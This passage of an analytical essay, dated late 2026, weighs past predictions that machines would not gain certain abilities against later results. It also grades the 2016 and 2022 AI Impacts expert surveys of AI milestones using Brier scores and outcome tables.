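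His other reason is older. Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* transcribes an April 2025 episode in which he and Tamay Besiroglu, with whom he was founding a company to automate work, compared AI to the Industrial Revolution, which needed changes in farming, transport, law and finance as well as more horsepower. In their view, very smart AI would likewise be only one of many changes needed. If the episode's title and the new median refer to roughly the same thing, Erdil's date has moved from about 2055 to 2040 in nineteen months. At that pace, even the longer forecasts in this debate would soon be short.

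### What would count against each side

Brooks predicts that the dexterity of robots in real use will still be "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036. Erdil expects robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed by the end of 2027. If they do so in ordinary, untidy homes, Brooks's prediction will be in doubt eight years early, and the sceptics will lose the best-supported part of their case. Erdil's 2040 forecast would be unaffected, since he expected this progress.

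If AI completed eight of Marcus's ten tasks by the end of 2027, that would weaken the claim that language models lack something basic. So would a model that joined a company knowing nothing about it and was better at the job after six months. Several years' worth of progress in one year, from a stock of chips that had hardly grown, would be strong evidence against Erdil's view. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who regards AI as a normal technology that will spread gradually, similarly wrote in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that his framework holds unless there is some discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself.

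Patel's forecast could be proved wrong by 2030. He expects AI to reach broad human-level ability within about a year of matching the best people at AI research. If developers have systems that good at research in 2028 but their models still can't edit his videos two years later, his reasoning will have failed, even if the models have proved many theorems. If people are still doing most AI research in 2030, he will have been wrong at an earlier step, about how much AI research resembles mathematics.

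## What people who dismissed AGI said about abilities machines now have

Brooks and Marcus wrote down what they expected and gave dates. Most people who dismissed AGI did neither, so it's hard to know whether they would also have dismissed the systems of 2026. Some would have, since a few said in print that machines couldn't do things they now do every day. But several of the best-known dismissals were about other topics, such as evil robots or uploaded minds, and nobody asked the speakers whether machines could write essays, write code or hold a conversation.

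A dated prediction about the ability itself is the best evidence, because events can contradict it directly. An argument implying that an ability is out of reach is weaker evidence, because people often accept an argument without drawing that conclusion, or mean it to apply only to the machines of their day. Later admissions are the weakest evidence, because the speaker already knows what happened, and "I didn't see it coming" can mean anything from "I thought it was impossible" to "I gave it one chance in ten".

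### Two predictions with dates

In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan gave ChatGPT a midterm from one of his courses at George Mason University, and it earned a D. He then bet the AI forecaster Matthew Barnett that no AI would get As on five out of six of his exams before 30 January 2029. GPT-4 came out in March and got an A on the same midterm. Caplan had won all of his earlier public bets that had come due, but he lost this one.

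Few cases are clearer than Caplan's. He named the ability and the date, marked the exams himself, and had just tried the best system available. GPT-4 can't have memorised the answers, because nearly all of its training data predated the exam. But his bet shows only which outcome he thought more likely, and he is an economist with no special knowledge of AI.

Alan Turing's prediction is much harder to assess. In a BBC radio discussion in January 1952, he described a game in which a judge questions a hidden machine and tries to tell whether it is human. The mathematician Max Newman suggested it would be a long time before a machine stood any chance "with no questions barred". Turing agreed: "at least 100 years, I should say."

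In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, had judges exchange typed messages with a person and a machine for five minutes, then say which was the person. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a shy young person who knew internet culture well, the judges picked it over the real person 73% of the time. Without that instruction, they picked it 36% of the time.

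The judges could ask whatever they liked, so a machine stood a chance 27 years before Turing's date. He may have had a longer and more searching interrogation in mind, because in 1950 he had made a different forecast for a five-minute game. He thought that by about 2000 an average judge would misidentify the machine at least 30% of the time, which was roughly 25 years too early. Turing was therefore too optimistic about the short game and probably too pessimistic about the long one. People who quote "at least 100 years" as an expert's blunder usually leave out the 1950 forecast. They also overlook that Turing didn't dismiss thinking machines. *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a 2015 post by the blogger Scott Alexander, includes a passage in which he expects them to "outstrip our feeble powers" before long.

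### Arguments from common sense

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician, was the first person to work full-time on machine translation. By 1960 he had concluded that fully automatic translation of high quality was impossible, and he tried to prove it with an example. John looks for his toy box and finds it, and the next sentence is "The box was in the pen." A translator has to see that "pen" means a playpen, because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel wrote that "no existing or imaginable program" could work this out. He thought the machine would need a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary, an idea he called "utterly chimerical".

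For more than fifty years he was right in practice, and anyone who planned a translation service around his advice did well. But language models now translate the passage correctly, so he was wrong to rule out every "imaginable" program. He assumed that somebody would have to write an encyclopedia to supply the facts, but a network learns the usual sizes of boxes and pens while it learns to predict text.

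Douglas Hofstadter, who had guessed wrong about chess in 1979, made a related argument in *The Atlantic* in 2018. He gave Google Translate a passage about a couple who own two of everything, including "his car and her car". The French word for "his" or "her" agrees with the car, not the owner, so the program produced "sa voiture et sa voiture", without adding "à lui" and "à elle" to distinguish the owners. Hofstadter thought that machines would translate admirably only when they were as full of ideas, emotions and experiences as people are, and that this was "still extremely far away". Language models could handle the passage about five years later. Whether they translate novels admirably is a matter of taste, but they evidently didn't need emotions to translate this passage correctly.

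Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who helped create the Winograd schemas, argued more cautiously in *The Singularity and the State of the Art in Artificial Intelligence* (2013) that machines were far below people at vision and at understanding language, and that advanced forms of both require reasoning about the real world. He concluded that superhuman general intelligence was "not imminent". Thirteen years later it still hasn't arrived, so he was right. But within about ten years machines had closed much of the gap in language, which was half of his case, so anyone defending the same conclusion in 2023 needed a new argument.

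The most quoted example comes from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who ran AI research at Facebook, later Meta. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in January 2022, he imagined putting an object on a table and pushing the table. Everyone knows that the object moves too. "There's no text in the world, I believe, that explains this," he said, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. GPT-4 came out fourteen months later and answered the question correctly.

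LeCun may well have been right that writers don't explain what happens to things on tables, but a model could still learn it from what they write. A story in which a waiter bumps into a table and the wine ends up in somebody's lap makes sense only if the glass moved. A network that has to predict the next words of thousands of such stories does better if it has learned that fact, even though no sentence states it.

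LeCun also said that no machine had as much common sense as a house cat, and he suggested not worrying about high-level reasoning and long-term planning until machines could do what cats do. Since then machines have proved famous theorems, while home robots still struggle with a cluttered room. LeCun was right that a great deal was missing in 2022, but high-level reasoning came before the abilities he wanted to work on first.

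### "Text alone cannot teach this"

LeCun's remark about the table was about one way of building machines, and he never said that no machine would have this knowledge soon. In the same interview, he said the best shot anyone had at intelligence was filling in blanks, which means predicting missing words or stretches of video. He thought that getting this to work on video would give researchers a path to some level of physical common sense.

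The claim that no machine will do something soon is wrong as soon as any machine does it, but the claim that text alone cannot teach it is wrong only if a machine does it after learning from nothing but text. GPT-4's success doesn't quite refute LeCun, because OpenAI designed it to take images as well as text, but DeepSeek-R1's does, because it learned from text alone. LeCun's remark was online by then, so models could have learned the answer from it, but they also answer correctly when asked about a tray or a sledge instead of a table.

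In 2022 LeCun had already explained why text was the easier material. A network that predicts a missing word can give a probability to every word in the dictionary, which is a list of perhaps 100,000 numbers. Nobody can list the possible next frames of a video. Even a tiny grey picture of 100 by 100 dots, with 256 shades for each dot, could be any of

$$256^{10{,}000}\approx 10^{24{,}082}$$

different images. Most of them are meaningless static, but a network still needs some way to spread its bets over the rest, and LeCun said that researchers had no idea how to do this properly. He was betting on video in spite of that, because it contains so much more information about the world.

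LeCun's broader claim, that text is not enough for human-level intelligence, is still unsettled. In a 2024 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he said that language models lack an understanding of the physical world and a persistent memory, among other things. Developers now also train models on pictures and sound, and reward them for solving hard problems, so it's unlikely that anyone will ever test the claim on a leading model trained on text alone.

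According to Gamble in *AI for the Real World*, LeCun has since started a company, AMI Labs, to build AI for factories, robots and other physical systems. This suggests he thinks machines can learn how objects behave. But in 2026 he told James Manyika that learning from video had turned out to be much harder than learning from text. Machines have therefore learned more from text than he expected, and less from video.

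### Uploaded minds and overpopulation on Mars

LeCun is also the source of a popular "science fiction" quotation, from an interview with the journalist Lee Gomes for *IEEE Spectrum* in February 2015. *Brains, real and metaphorical* includes parts of the interview. Gomes said he doubted that LeCun expected people to be downloading their consciousness into computers in 30 years, and LeCun answered, "Not anytime soon." When Gomes suggested "or ever", LeCun objected that you can't say never. He said some things are worth worrying about today, and others are "so far out that we can write science fiction about it".

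So the question was about uploading minds, which nobody has done. LeCun was much less dismissive of intelligent machines, which he called "clearly a matter of time" in an interview with Piatetsky (2014), *Part 2 of the Interview with Yann LeCun*. Three years later he made an ordinary long forecast, that machines as intelligent as people were decades away (Castellanos, 2017, *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away From Matching*).

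In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He said it might become a problem in hundreds or thousands of years, but he couldn't see how to work on it productively now. The forum post *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* ("UFAI" is short for "unfriendly AI") has a fuller version of his remarks, in which he also worried that smart machines might push people out of their jobs much faster than industrialisation had pushed them off farms.

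He kept saying both things. Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, heard him say both at a conference in San Francisco. In 2017 he told a Stanford audience that he had a hard time thinking of an industry that AI wouldn't transform in the next several years (Lynch, 2017). If he believed that, he probably wouldn't have called the office software of 2026 science fiction.

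"Hundreds of years" was still overconfident. In another interview in 2015, he said he didn't know what would happen in five years. If so, he couldn't know that evil AI was centuries away.

In 2023 Ng told TIME that he had been "quite bullish about AGI" in 2010, when he urged Google to train neural networks with vast amounts of data and computing power. Google agreed, and he founded the Google Brain team, so he clearly expected a lot from large networks. His optimism about AGI is less certain, because the evidence is his own memory, reported when it had become flattering to have believed in AGI early. He could have been sincere both in this and in the Mars remark if he thought that large networks were the right approach but would take a long time to produce AGI. In 2023 he still called AGI "quite far".

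A lesson from Ng's course *AI For Everyone* is a better guide to what he expected. He recorded the lesson, since reposted as *What machine learning can and cannot do Part 5*, by March 2019, when the Montreal AI Ethics Institute reviewed the course in *Andrew Ng's AI For Everyone* (2019). His rule of thumb was that machines could do, now or soon, almost anything a person can do with a second of thought. His examples of what they couldn't do were writing a 50-page market report and writing a sympathetic email to a customer whose niece's birthday present had arrived late. He warned that a system trained on 1,000 such emails might answer every customer with "Thank you for your email", and he didn't know whether even 100,000 would be enough.

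ChatGPT could write that email in November 2022, as a learner noted on the course's forum in *What AI can not do*. Ng had accurately described the machines of 2019 and hadn't made a forecast. But his reasoning about data was weak, with the same gap as Bar-Hillel's. He counted examples of the task itself, but a language model learns to write from all kinds of text and needs few sample emails or none.

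LeCun was also describing the present when he said in AI Podcast Clips' *Yann LeCun* that the talking assistant in the film *Her* was "still way out of reach". He added that he could name the first two obstacles but didn't know how many came after them. It's unfair to quote either man's remark as a failed prediction.

### What people admitted afterwards

In December 2023, when Aaronson asked his readers whether they had foreseen the boom in generative AI, Davis replied that he hadn't foreseen it at all in 2010, 2016 or 2019. Of these dates, 2019 is the most interesting because OpenAI announced GPT-2 that February. Davis also recalled that in about 1988 he had predicted "with perfect confidence" that nobody would ever have anything like YouTube. He hadn't realised how much bandwidth could grow.

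Peter Norvig, co-author of the standard AI textbook, said he had been torn about Ray Kurzweil for a decade. Some of Kurzweil's predictions seemed wildly optimistic to him and based on little more than drawing an exponential curve. But Kurzweil had a better record than he did, so Norvig trusted Kurzweil's predictions more than his own, and increasingly so over time.

Neither of them said that he would have called ChatGPT impossible. Davis's words are also consistent with having given it one chance in ten. Belkin, replying to the same question, went further and said that the theory of the time had seemed to rule out such progress. Another reader had used neural networks in particle physics twenty years earlier, when a "huge" one had a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons and needed special hardware. He wrote that he would "NEVER" have predicted ChatGPT. These admissions are about as believable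 as Belkin's, though the host had already made his own, which makes it easier for others to do the same.

The physicist Mark Srednicki proposed a test to show how far away human-level AI was. He would be impressed by a machine that found the "elementary" proof of the prime number theorem, which describes how prime numbers thin out, given only the elementary facts the proof requires. He pointed out that ChatGPT hadn't even learned to multiply. Less than three years later, as Mowshowitz reported, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a much deeper statement about prime numbers. Nobody can easily run Srednicki's own test, because any good model has read the proof, but machines very quickly covered the distance he meant it to show.

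Hofstadter's admission deserves more weight than the others because his earlier views are on record. In June 2022 he wrote in *The Economist* that GPT-3 was clueless. Asked when Egypt had been transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, it had answered October 2016. A year later he told the interviewer Amy Jo Kim that some of his core beliefs were collapsing. He had thought machines that rival people were too remote to worry about, but now he feared that they would soon leave humanity "in the dust". His 2018 article confirms that he had thought them remote. However, his new fear is poor evidence that AGI is near, because someone who has been badly wrong in one direction can easily overshoot in the other.

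### How the cases divide, and who gets quoted

The table leaves out remarks that only described the machines of the day.

| Who and when | What the statement was about | Verdict in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bar-Hillel, 1960 | Fully automatic translation of high quality | Ruled it out, wrong |
| Hofstadter, 2018 | Admirable translation any time soon | Ruled it out, wrong for everyday text |
| LeCun, 2022 | A text-trained model that knows what happens on a pushed table | Ruled it out, wrong |
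| Caplan, 2023 | As on five of six economics exams by 2029 | Bet against it, wrong |
| Davis, 2013 | Superhuman general intelligence any time soon | Ruled it out, right so far |
| LeCun, 2015 | Uploading a mind any time soon | Ruled it out, right so far |
| Turing, 1952 | A machine that can pass for a person | Expected it, probably too late |
| Ng, 2015 | Machines that compete for jobs in all kinds of fields | Expected it |
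| Ng, 2015 | AI turning evil | Never asked about present abilities |
| Norvig | No dated forecast | Never asked |

In four of the ten entries, the speaker ruled out something that machines now do, and in two the speaker ruled out something that still hasn't happened. In two more the speaker expected the ability, and in the last two nobody had asked about it. The four mistaken statements all concern language, or knowledge that a machine could get from language. The two that still hold concern much larger things, a superhuman mind and a copied mind.

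Four wrong out of six looks like a terrible record for people who say that machines won't do something. But these six are nothing like a random sample. Caplan's bet and LeCun's table are famous *because* they failed, and nobody passes around a prediction that something wouldn't happen when it then didn't. Let $q$ be the share of all such statements that turn out wrong, and suppose people are $r$ times as likely to quote a wrong one as a right one. Then the share of wrong statements among those quoted is

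$$\frac{rq}{rq+(1-q)}$$

If 5% of the statements are wrong and people quote the wrong ones 20 times as often as the right ones, about half of the quotations will be wrong. With the same invented factor of 20, we would expect four wrong quotations out of six if only about 9% of all such statements were wrong. Nobody has measured the real factor, which could be smaller or larger.

Journalists also select which experts to quote. In *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, Alexander complained that articles about expert views on dangerous AI kept quoting the same few sceptics, usually Ng and LeCun. He listed prominent researchers who took powerful AI seriously. One of them, David McAllester, expected computers that people could converse with easily, and thought the public would first notice them in automated help systems that were genuinely helpful. Ng later used roughly the same task, writing the email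 to the disappointed aunt or uncle, as an example of what AI couldn't do.

Alexander chose the people on his list because they held this view, so the list, like the newspapers' quotations, can't show how common the view was. Finding that out requires asking many researchers the same questions before the answers are known, as AI Impacts did in 2016.

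## What AI researchers surveyed in 2016 and 2022 expected of machines

AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers in 2016 when machines would have 32 specific abilities, and repeated the questions in 2022. Researchers who placed AGI many decades away expected, as a group, that machines would write essays or programs sooner than that. In 2016 they expected nearly all of the 32 abilities within about ten years. They got the overall pace roughly right but were bad at predicting which abilities would come first. In 2022 they predicted that several things machines had already done were still years away.

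### How the survey worked

Grace and colleagues wrote to 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 of them answered in May and June 2016. Each respondent saw four of the 32 milestones, picked at random, so only 24 to 52 people judged each one. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, and the other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years.

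A milestone counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could achieve it in under a year by choosing to try. Machines may not have achieved some feasible milestones simply because no one tried, so anyone who judges the forecasts by public results will tend to undercount what was feasible.

Most of the task descriptions, which AI Impacts prints in full, are fairly strict. The school history essay has to earn high marks and get past plagiarism detectors. The laundry robot has to fold as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee. The imitation Taylor Swift song has to fool experienced listeners.

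Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys like this may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. Grace and colleagues tried to prevent this by leaving the subject out of the invitation, and they compared the people who replied with a random sample of those who hadn't. Respondents had spent an average of 8.6 years in the field, compared with 11.1 for the sample of non-respondents, but seniority made no clear difference to when respondents expected HLMI. The two groups may still have differed in attitude, since four in five of the people invited didn't reply.

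### Two people mark the 2016 forecasts

Levermore (2023), a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, assessed all 32 milestones in February 2023. He estimated that the respondents had expected machines to reach about nine of them by then, and he judged that machines had reached ten. Some of these judgments were borderline, and he thought the true number could be from 7 to 15.

He also worked out a Brier score from the answers of the half who had given years. If a milestone's 50% date had passed but its 90% date hadn't, he treated the forecast as 50%. If even the 50% date was still to come, he treated it as 10%. This left one milestone at 90%, seven at 50% and 24 at 10%. Machines had reached the one at 90% (poker), three of the seven and six of the 24, so the score is

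$$\frac{1\times 0.01+7\times 0.25+6\times 0.81+18\times 0.01}{32}\approx 0.21$$

The respondents' score of 0.21 is only slightly better than the 0.25 that anyone can get by always saying 50%. A person who knew that ten of the 32 milestones would happen, but not which ten, could also have scored 0.21 by giving each one a 31% chance. Nobody knew the total in 2016, so the respondents deserve credit for getting it about right. Judging by the score, they deserve much less credit for picking the right milestones.

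Levermore then checked whether earlier or later dates would have scored better. Multiplying every predicted wait by 1.5 would have given a score of 0.27, and dividing every wait by 1.5 would have given 0.29. Even a factor of 1.2 in either direction made the score worse. So in early 2023, someone more sceptical or more enthusiastic than the researchers would not have beaten them by moving all their dates later or earlier.

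He also shuffled the dates among the milestones at random, which gave a score of 0.31, and concluded that the researchers had some idea of which areas would move fastest. But he tried only one shuffle, and it scored worse than the average for all possible shuffles, which is about 0.27 using his method. The researchers still did better than that average, but by about half as much as his figure suggests. Machines had moved faster than the researchers forecast in writing text and code, and slower in games and robotics.

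In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander marked the same forecasts a few months later and counted eleven successes. His list differs from Levermore's only on the school essay, which Levermore had failed and Alexander passed. GPT-4 came out between the two gradings, so they may both have been right at the time. Alexander was not sure of all eleven. When he marked the 2022 survey in the same article, he listed two of them, speech transcription and making video of a scene from new angles, as not yet achieved.

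By his count, machines reached six milestones earlier than forecast and six later, though his own table has at least seven late ones. He called the forecasts' accuracy "mind-boggling". His best example was the essay milestone, which the researchers had forecast for 2023 and machines reached that year.

But that forecast came from only half of the sample. The researchers who had to give probabilities gave machines a 25% chance of writing the essay by 2026 and a 50% chance by 2036. Grace and colleagues combined the two halves and got a forecast of 2026. The essay is a poor example of foresight because one group of researchers was exactly right and another, chosen at random from the same people, was 13 years too late.

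### The 2022 survey

AI Impacts ran the survey again between June and August 2022. Almost all the questions were the same, and only about 6% of the respondents had taken part before.

By mid-2023 machines had reached nine of the milestones on Alexander's stricter list, all earlier than the 2022 median forecast. Eight of them were reached within a year of the survey and before the date by which respondents gave them a 10% chance. If the respondents had been well calibrated, only about three of the 32 milestones would ever be reached before their 10% dates. (Alexander calls the range from the 10% date to the 90% date a 90% confidence interval, but it is an 80% one.)

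Machines had reached three of these nine before the survey began. In 2019 the program Pluribus beat elite professionals at poker, including a World Series of Poker champion, but in 2022 the median respondent thought this level of play was five years away. By 2021 machines had also learned to group pictures of unfamiliar objects and to write simple Python programs, both of which the respondents expected in 2025.

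Some respondents may have seen an old achievement on a list of future ones and decided that they had misunderstood the question, although a few did answer "zero years". Alexander tested this explanation with five other milestones that nobody could have mistaken for old achievements. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released less than four months after the survey closed, reached all five. The median forecasts for them had been four, five, five, nine and ten years. By AI Impacts' definition, the correct answer was again zero, because a leading laboratory was less than a year from achieving them.

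Alexander's judges were generous to ChatGPT, though. One of the five milestones was to answer simple factual questions better than an expert with internet access, using answers found on the internet. The ChatGPT of 2022 couldn't search the internet and often invented facts. Another was to explain a machine's moves in any computer game that machines play well, in a way that seems complete to a layperson. A strict judge could have failed ChatGPT on both, which would make the 2022 respondents look somewhat better, but they would still have been wrong about poker and Python.

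Part of the explanation may be that each researcher knows only a small part of machine learning. AI Impacts assigned the milestones at random, so a person who worked on medical images might have had to predict when a program would win at poker without having followed poker programs. This is a reasonable excuse for the individuals, but it also means that the expert forecast for an ability often comes from several dozen people who have no special knowledge of it.

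The respondents were no better at predicting the order of events. Alexander put the correlation between the tasks they expected soonest and the tasks machines achieved at only 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. The first thing they expected machines to do was beat the best players of Angry Birds, a phone game. Respondents in 2016 had also expected that within a few years, and it still hadn't happened.

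### Platt's law

The writer Charles Platt observed that whenever people are asked, they seem to put powerful AI about thirty years away. Alexander calls this Platt's law and thinks something similar happened with the milestones. A researcher who has never thought about when machines will write essays may pick a number that sounds right for a moderately hard problem, such as seven years, and the same number would sound right in both 2016 and 2022.

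Suppose people always say that a task is $w$ years away, and the survey takes place in year $s$. If machines manage the task in year $T$, the forecast is too late by

$$s+w-T\ \text{years}$$

With $w=7$ and $T=2023$, the error is zero for a survey in 2016 and six years for one in 2022. The 2016 respondents look much better at forecasting, although both groups predicted a wait of seven years.

Alexander found that the milestone dates moved later by a median of three years between the surveys. They would have moved six years later if they had followed Platt's law perfectly, and not at all if the respondents had held fixed views and learned nothing new.

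Some of these changes were sensible. In 2016 the median respondent expected laundry-folding robots by late 2021. None existed in the summer of 2022, so moving the date to 2027 was a fair response to slow progress. The same is true of the new dates for StarCraft and Angry Birds. Platt's law is a better explanation for the essay forecast, which moved from 2023 to 2025 even though GPT-3 had been writing passable prose for two years. It explains the poker forecast better still, because that date moved from 2019 to 2027 after machines had already won.

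But the 2022 respondents gave much earlier dates for three tasks: proving publishable mathematical theorems (by 29 years), succeeding in a hard university mathematics contest (by 24), and writing a best-selling novel (by 14). They therefore weren't just repeating familiar estimates, and their mathematics forecasts were much more accurate than the 2016 group's. When AI Impacts asked again in October 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, most of the 32 dates moved earlier.

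The 2019 survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) is of limited help in tracing how expectations changed between 2016 and 2022. Its designers reworded many of the questions, including the definition of HLMI, and AI Impacts warns that much of the data can't be compared directly with the other surveys. The warning is sensible because researchers' answers depend strongly on wording.

### 2061 or 2138

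In the 2016 survey, question wording had its largest effect on forecasts of AGI itself. Most respondents estimated when HLMI, which covers every *task*, would arrive. Others estimated when labour would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could be built to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. The combined answers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061 and of full automation by 2138.

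An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Full automation should therefore come no later than HLMI, yet the respondents put it 77 years later. AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to the two questions, so it's very unlikely that the gap arose because one group contained more sceptics.

The plain medians are even stranger, with HLMI expected in 40 years but machines that could replace AI researchers in 50. Together, these answers imply that machines would do everything better than people a decade before they could do the respondents' own job. Respondents also gave HLMI a 10% chance within 20 years, but gave full automation only a 0.01% chance.

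Differences between the questions may explain part of the 77-year gap, but they don't seem large enough to explain all of it. Respondents first estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, and then named a job they expected to be among the last to go. They therefore had a very hard-to-automate job in mind when they estimated the date of full automation. The HLMI question also excluded work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, while the definition of full automation did not.

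Alexander's explanation is that many respondents had no settled view and made one up on the spot. He compares this with a 2010 American poll in which more people supported "gays" serving in the military than supported "homosexuals" doing so. In Grace and colleagues' data, a third of respondents said they had thought only a little, or very little, about when something like HLMI would arrive. But 39% said they had thought about it a lot or a great deal, so inexperience can't be the full explanation.

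The gap between the dates for HLMI and full automation has persisted. In the 2022 survey the dates were 2060 for HLMI and 2164 for full automation, and in the 2023 survey they were 2047 and 2116. People can therefore quote the same surveys to show that experts expect AGI within a working lifetime or that it's more than a century away. Neither reading supports ignoring AGI, because even the 2016 respondents who forecast full automation gave it a 10% chance within 20 years.

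Some summaries of the 2016 survey, including Levermore's, give 2056 for HLMI. That date, which also appears as 2057, is the median answer from respondents who named the year for a 50% chance, which was 40 years away. Respondents who gave probabilities instead put the chance of HLMI within 40 years at only 30%. The 2061 date combines both groups, and it is later partly because the second group was more cautious.

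Neither date is a mistake. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) points out that an analyst has to make several judgments in fitting a curve to each person's three answers and in combining the curves. Katja Grace, who has led all of the surveys, says in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people should treat the forecasts as rough estimates. She still prefers them to the unstated guesses that governments would otherwise rely on. That seems right, as long as nobody treats a difference of five years as meaningful.

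### The ten-year forecasts come due

Twenty-eight of the 32 medians from 2016 were ten years or less, so those dates have now passed. The table lists twelve of the milestones, with the plain median from respondents who answered in years.

| Milestone | 50% date given in 2016 | 50% date given in 2022 | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | Met in 2019 |
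| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2024 | Doubtful: unmet in 2023, and few have tried |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players by watching the screen | 2021 | 2025 | Not met, though a program came close in 2019 |
| Fold laundry like a shop employee | 2021 | 2027 | Not met |
| Write a history essay that earns high marks | 2023 | 2025 | Met in 2023, according to Alexander |
| Write simple Python programs | 2026 | 2025 | Met in 2021 |
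| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy room | 2026 | 2027 | Met by 2023, according to Levermore |
| Compose a song good enough for the US Top 40 | 2026 | 2029 | Doubtful |
| Assemble any Lego set | 2026 | 2027 | Not met |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km on two legs | 2026 | 2032 | Met in 2026, judging by a longer race |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2051 | 2027 | Met in 2025 |
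| Prove theorems that top journals would publish | 2066 | 2037 | Met in 2026, except perhaps for choosing the theorems |

Whether machines have met the forecasts for games depends heavily on the word "feasible". In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of StarCraft II and ranked above 99.8% of active players. It didn't win half its games against the very best players, and it received information directly from the game instead of watching a screen. DeepMind then moved on to other things, so nobody knows whether another year of work would have been enough. Angry Birds has attracted mostly small academic teams, and a leading laboratory might well have won years ago if it had tried. In both 2023 gradings, machines also fail at playing every Atari game better than a professional tester, although in 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat the usual human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard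 set.

This excuse doesn't apply to laundry, because several well-funded companies are trying hard to build robots that fold it. Ege Erdil, who is fairly hopeful about robots, expects them to reach roughly human speed only by the end of 2027. Building with Lego requires even more dexterity. No company has shown a general-purpose robot that can build whatever set it is given, and in 2026 Rodney Brooks reported very slow progress in robot hands.

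Running turned out to be much easier for robots than folding. The Associated Press reported that in April 2026 a humanoid robot built by the Chinese phone maker Honor ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, about seven minutes faster than the human world record. At that pace it would cover 5 km in just under 12 minutes, compared with a human road record of 12 minutes and 49 seconds. The 2016 median forecast for a robot outrunning humans over 5 km was right almost to the month, and the 2022 median was six years too late.

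It is unclear whether a machine has produced a song "good enough to reach the Top 40", because this is hard to test unless the song gets there. In November 2025 a song credited to an AI act called Breaking Rust topped Billboard's chart of country downloads, but a few thousand sales are enough to do that. Reaching the Top 40 depends on fame and marketing as well as the music, so a machine could have met the standard without anyone finding out.

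The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in November 2025 that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam problems. The best human entrant had scored 90. The problems had been public for almost a year, which normally leaves some doubt about the score, but machines have since solved much harder problems that had no published answers.

### Right about the total, wrong about the order

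The researchers who gave probabilities make it easy to check the total, because their ten-year forecasts came due in mid-2026. If you add up the median probabilities for all 32 milestones, they come to about 13 expected successes. Alexander's eleven, plus the race, the Putnam and the theorems, make 14. A lenient judge could add translation, reading aloud, Atari, telephone banking, recognising an object from one picture and the two song milestones, which would make 21. (The final marks will have to wait until mid-2027, because "feasible" gives a laboratory a year to do the work.)

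So the researchers were about right, or somewhat too cautious, about how many milestones machines would reach, but they had almost no idea which ones. On the strict count, they had given an average probability of 41% to the milestones that machines reached and 40% to those that machines missed. On the lenient count, the averages were 42% and 38%. Giving every milestone a 40% chance would have been about as accurate.

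The researchers who gave years expected more successes, about 18 or 19, and were far too confident. They thought nine milestones were 90% likely to be feasible within ten years, so eight of these should have happened. On the strict count only four did: poker, grouping unfamiliar objects, sorting long lists of numbers, and answering factual questions. The five failures were laundry, Angry Birds, StarCraft, learning Atari games in 20 minutes, and telephone banking, though the last is arguable. The researchers gave four other milestones a chance of 10% or less, and two of those happened.

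If Levermore's method is applied to the same people's forecasts at ten years, the Brier score comes to

$$\frac{4\times 0.01+5\times 0.81+19\times 0.25+2\times 0.81+2\times 0.01}{32}\approx 0.33$$

Levermore says that picking probabilities at random would score 0.33. Counting the telephone banking milestone as met improves the researchers' score only to 0.30. In 2023, the same researchers had scored a respectable 0.21. Their score got worse mainly because the robots and game players they had been sure of did not arrive, and machines reached the two mathematical milestones they had nearly ruled out.

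This is a reason to be cautious about early gradings of forecasts in general. In 2023, Levermore rightly cautioned that it was probably too soon to get a good picture, and said that another five years would provide about twice as much data.

### Mathematics, which came forty years early

The 2016 respondents' largest mistake was about mathematical research. Their median forecast for machines that prove publishable theorems was 50 years, ten years later than their median for machines that do every task better than people. These forecasts can't both be right, since proving theorems is one of those tasks, but they show that respondents expected mathematics to be among the last tasks machines would master.

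The full description of the milestone requires machines to work "routinely and autonomously" and to come up with the theorems as well as the proofs. Alexander's table shortens this to proving new theorems of the right difficulty, which machines have clearly done. An OpenAI model settled the Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations in September 2026, as Aaronson recounted, and Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. It is less certain that machines have met the full description, because Toby Ord and others have seen little sign of AI asking deep questions of its own. But choosing a theorem that a journal would print is much easier than founding a new field, and models already produce decent results with little or no human help.

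The people surveyed in 2022 knew more and moved the date from 2066 to 2037, which was still more than ten years too late. AI Impacts' most recent survey was off by even more on a similar question. According to Todd, more than a thousand researchers were surveyed in December 2024, and their median forecast for when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium problems, was about 2054. The Navier–Stokes solution came 21 months later. These researchers had much less excuse than the 2016 respondents, because they had already seen ChatGPT and GPT-4, and OpenAI had released its first reasoning model three months before.

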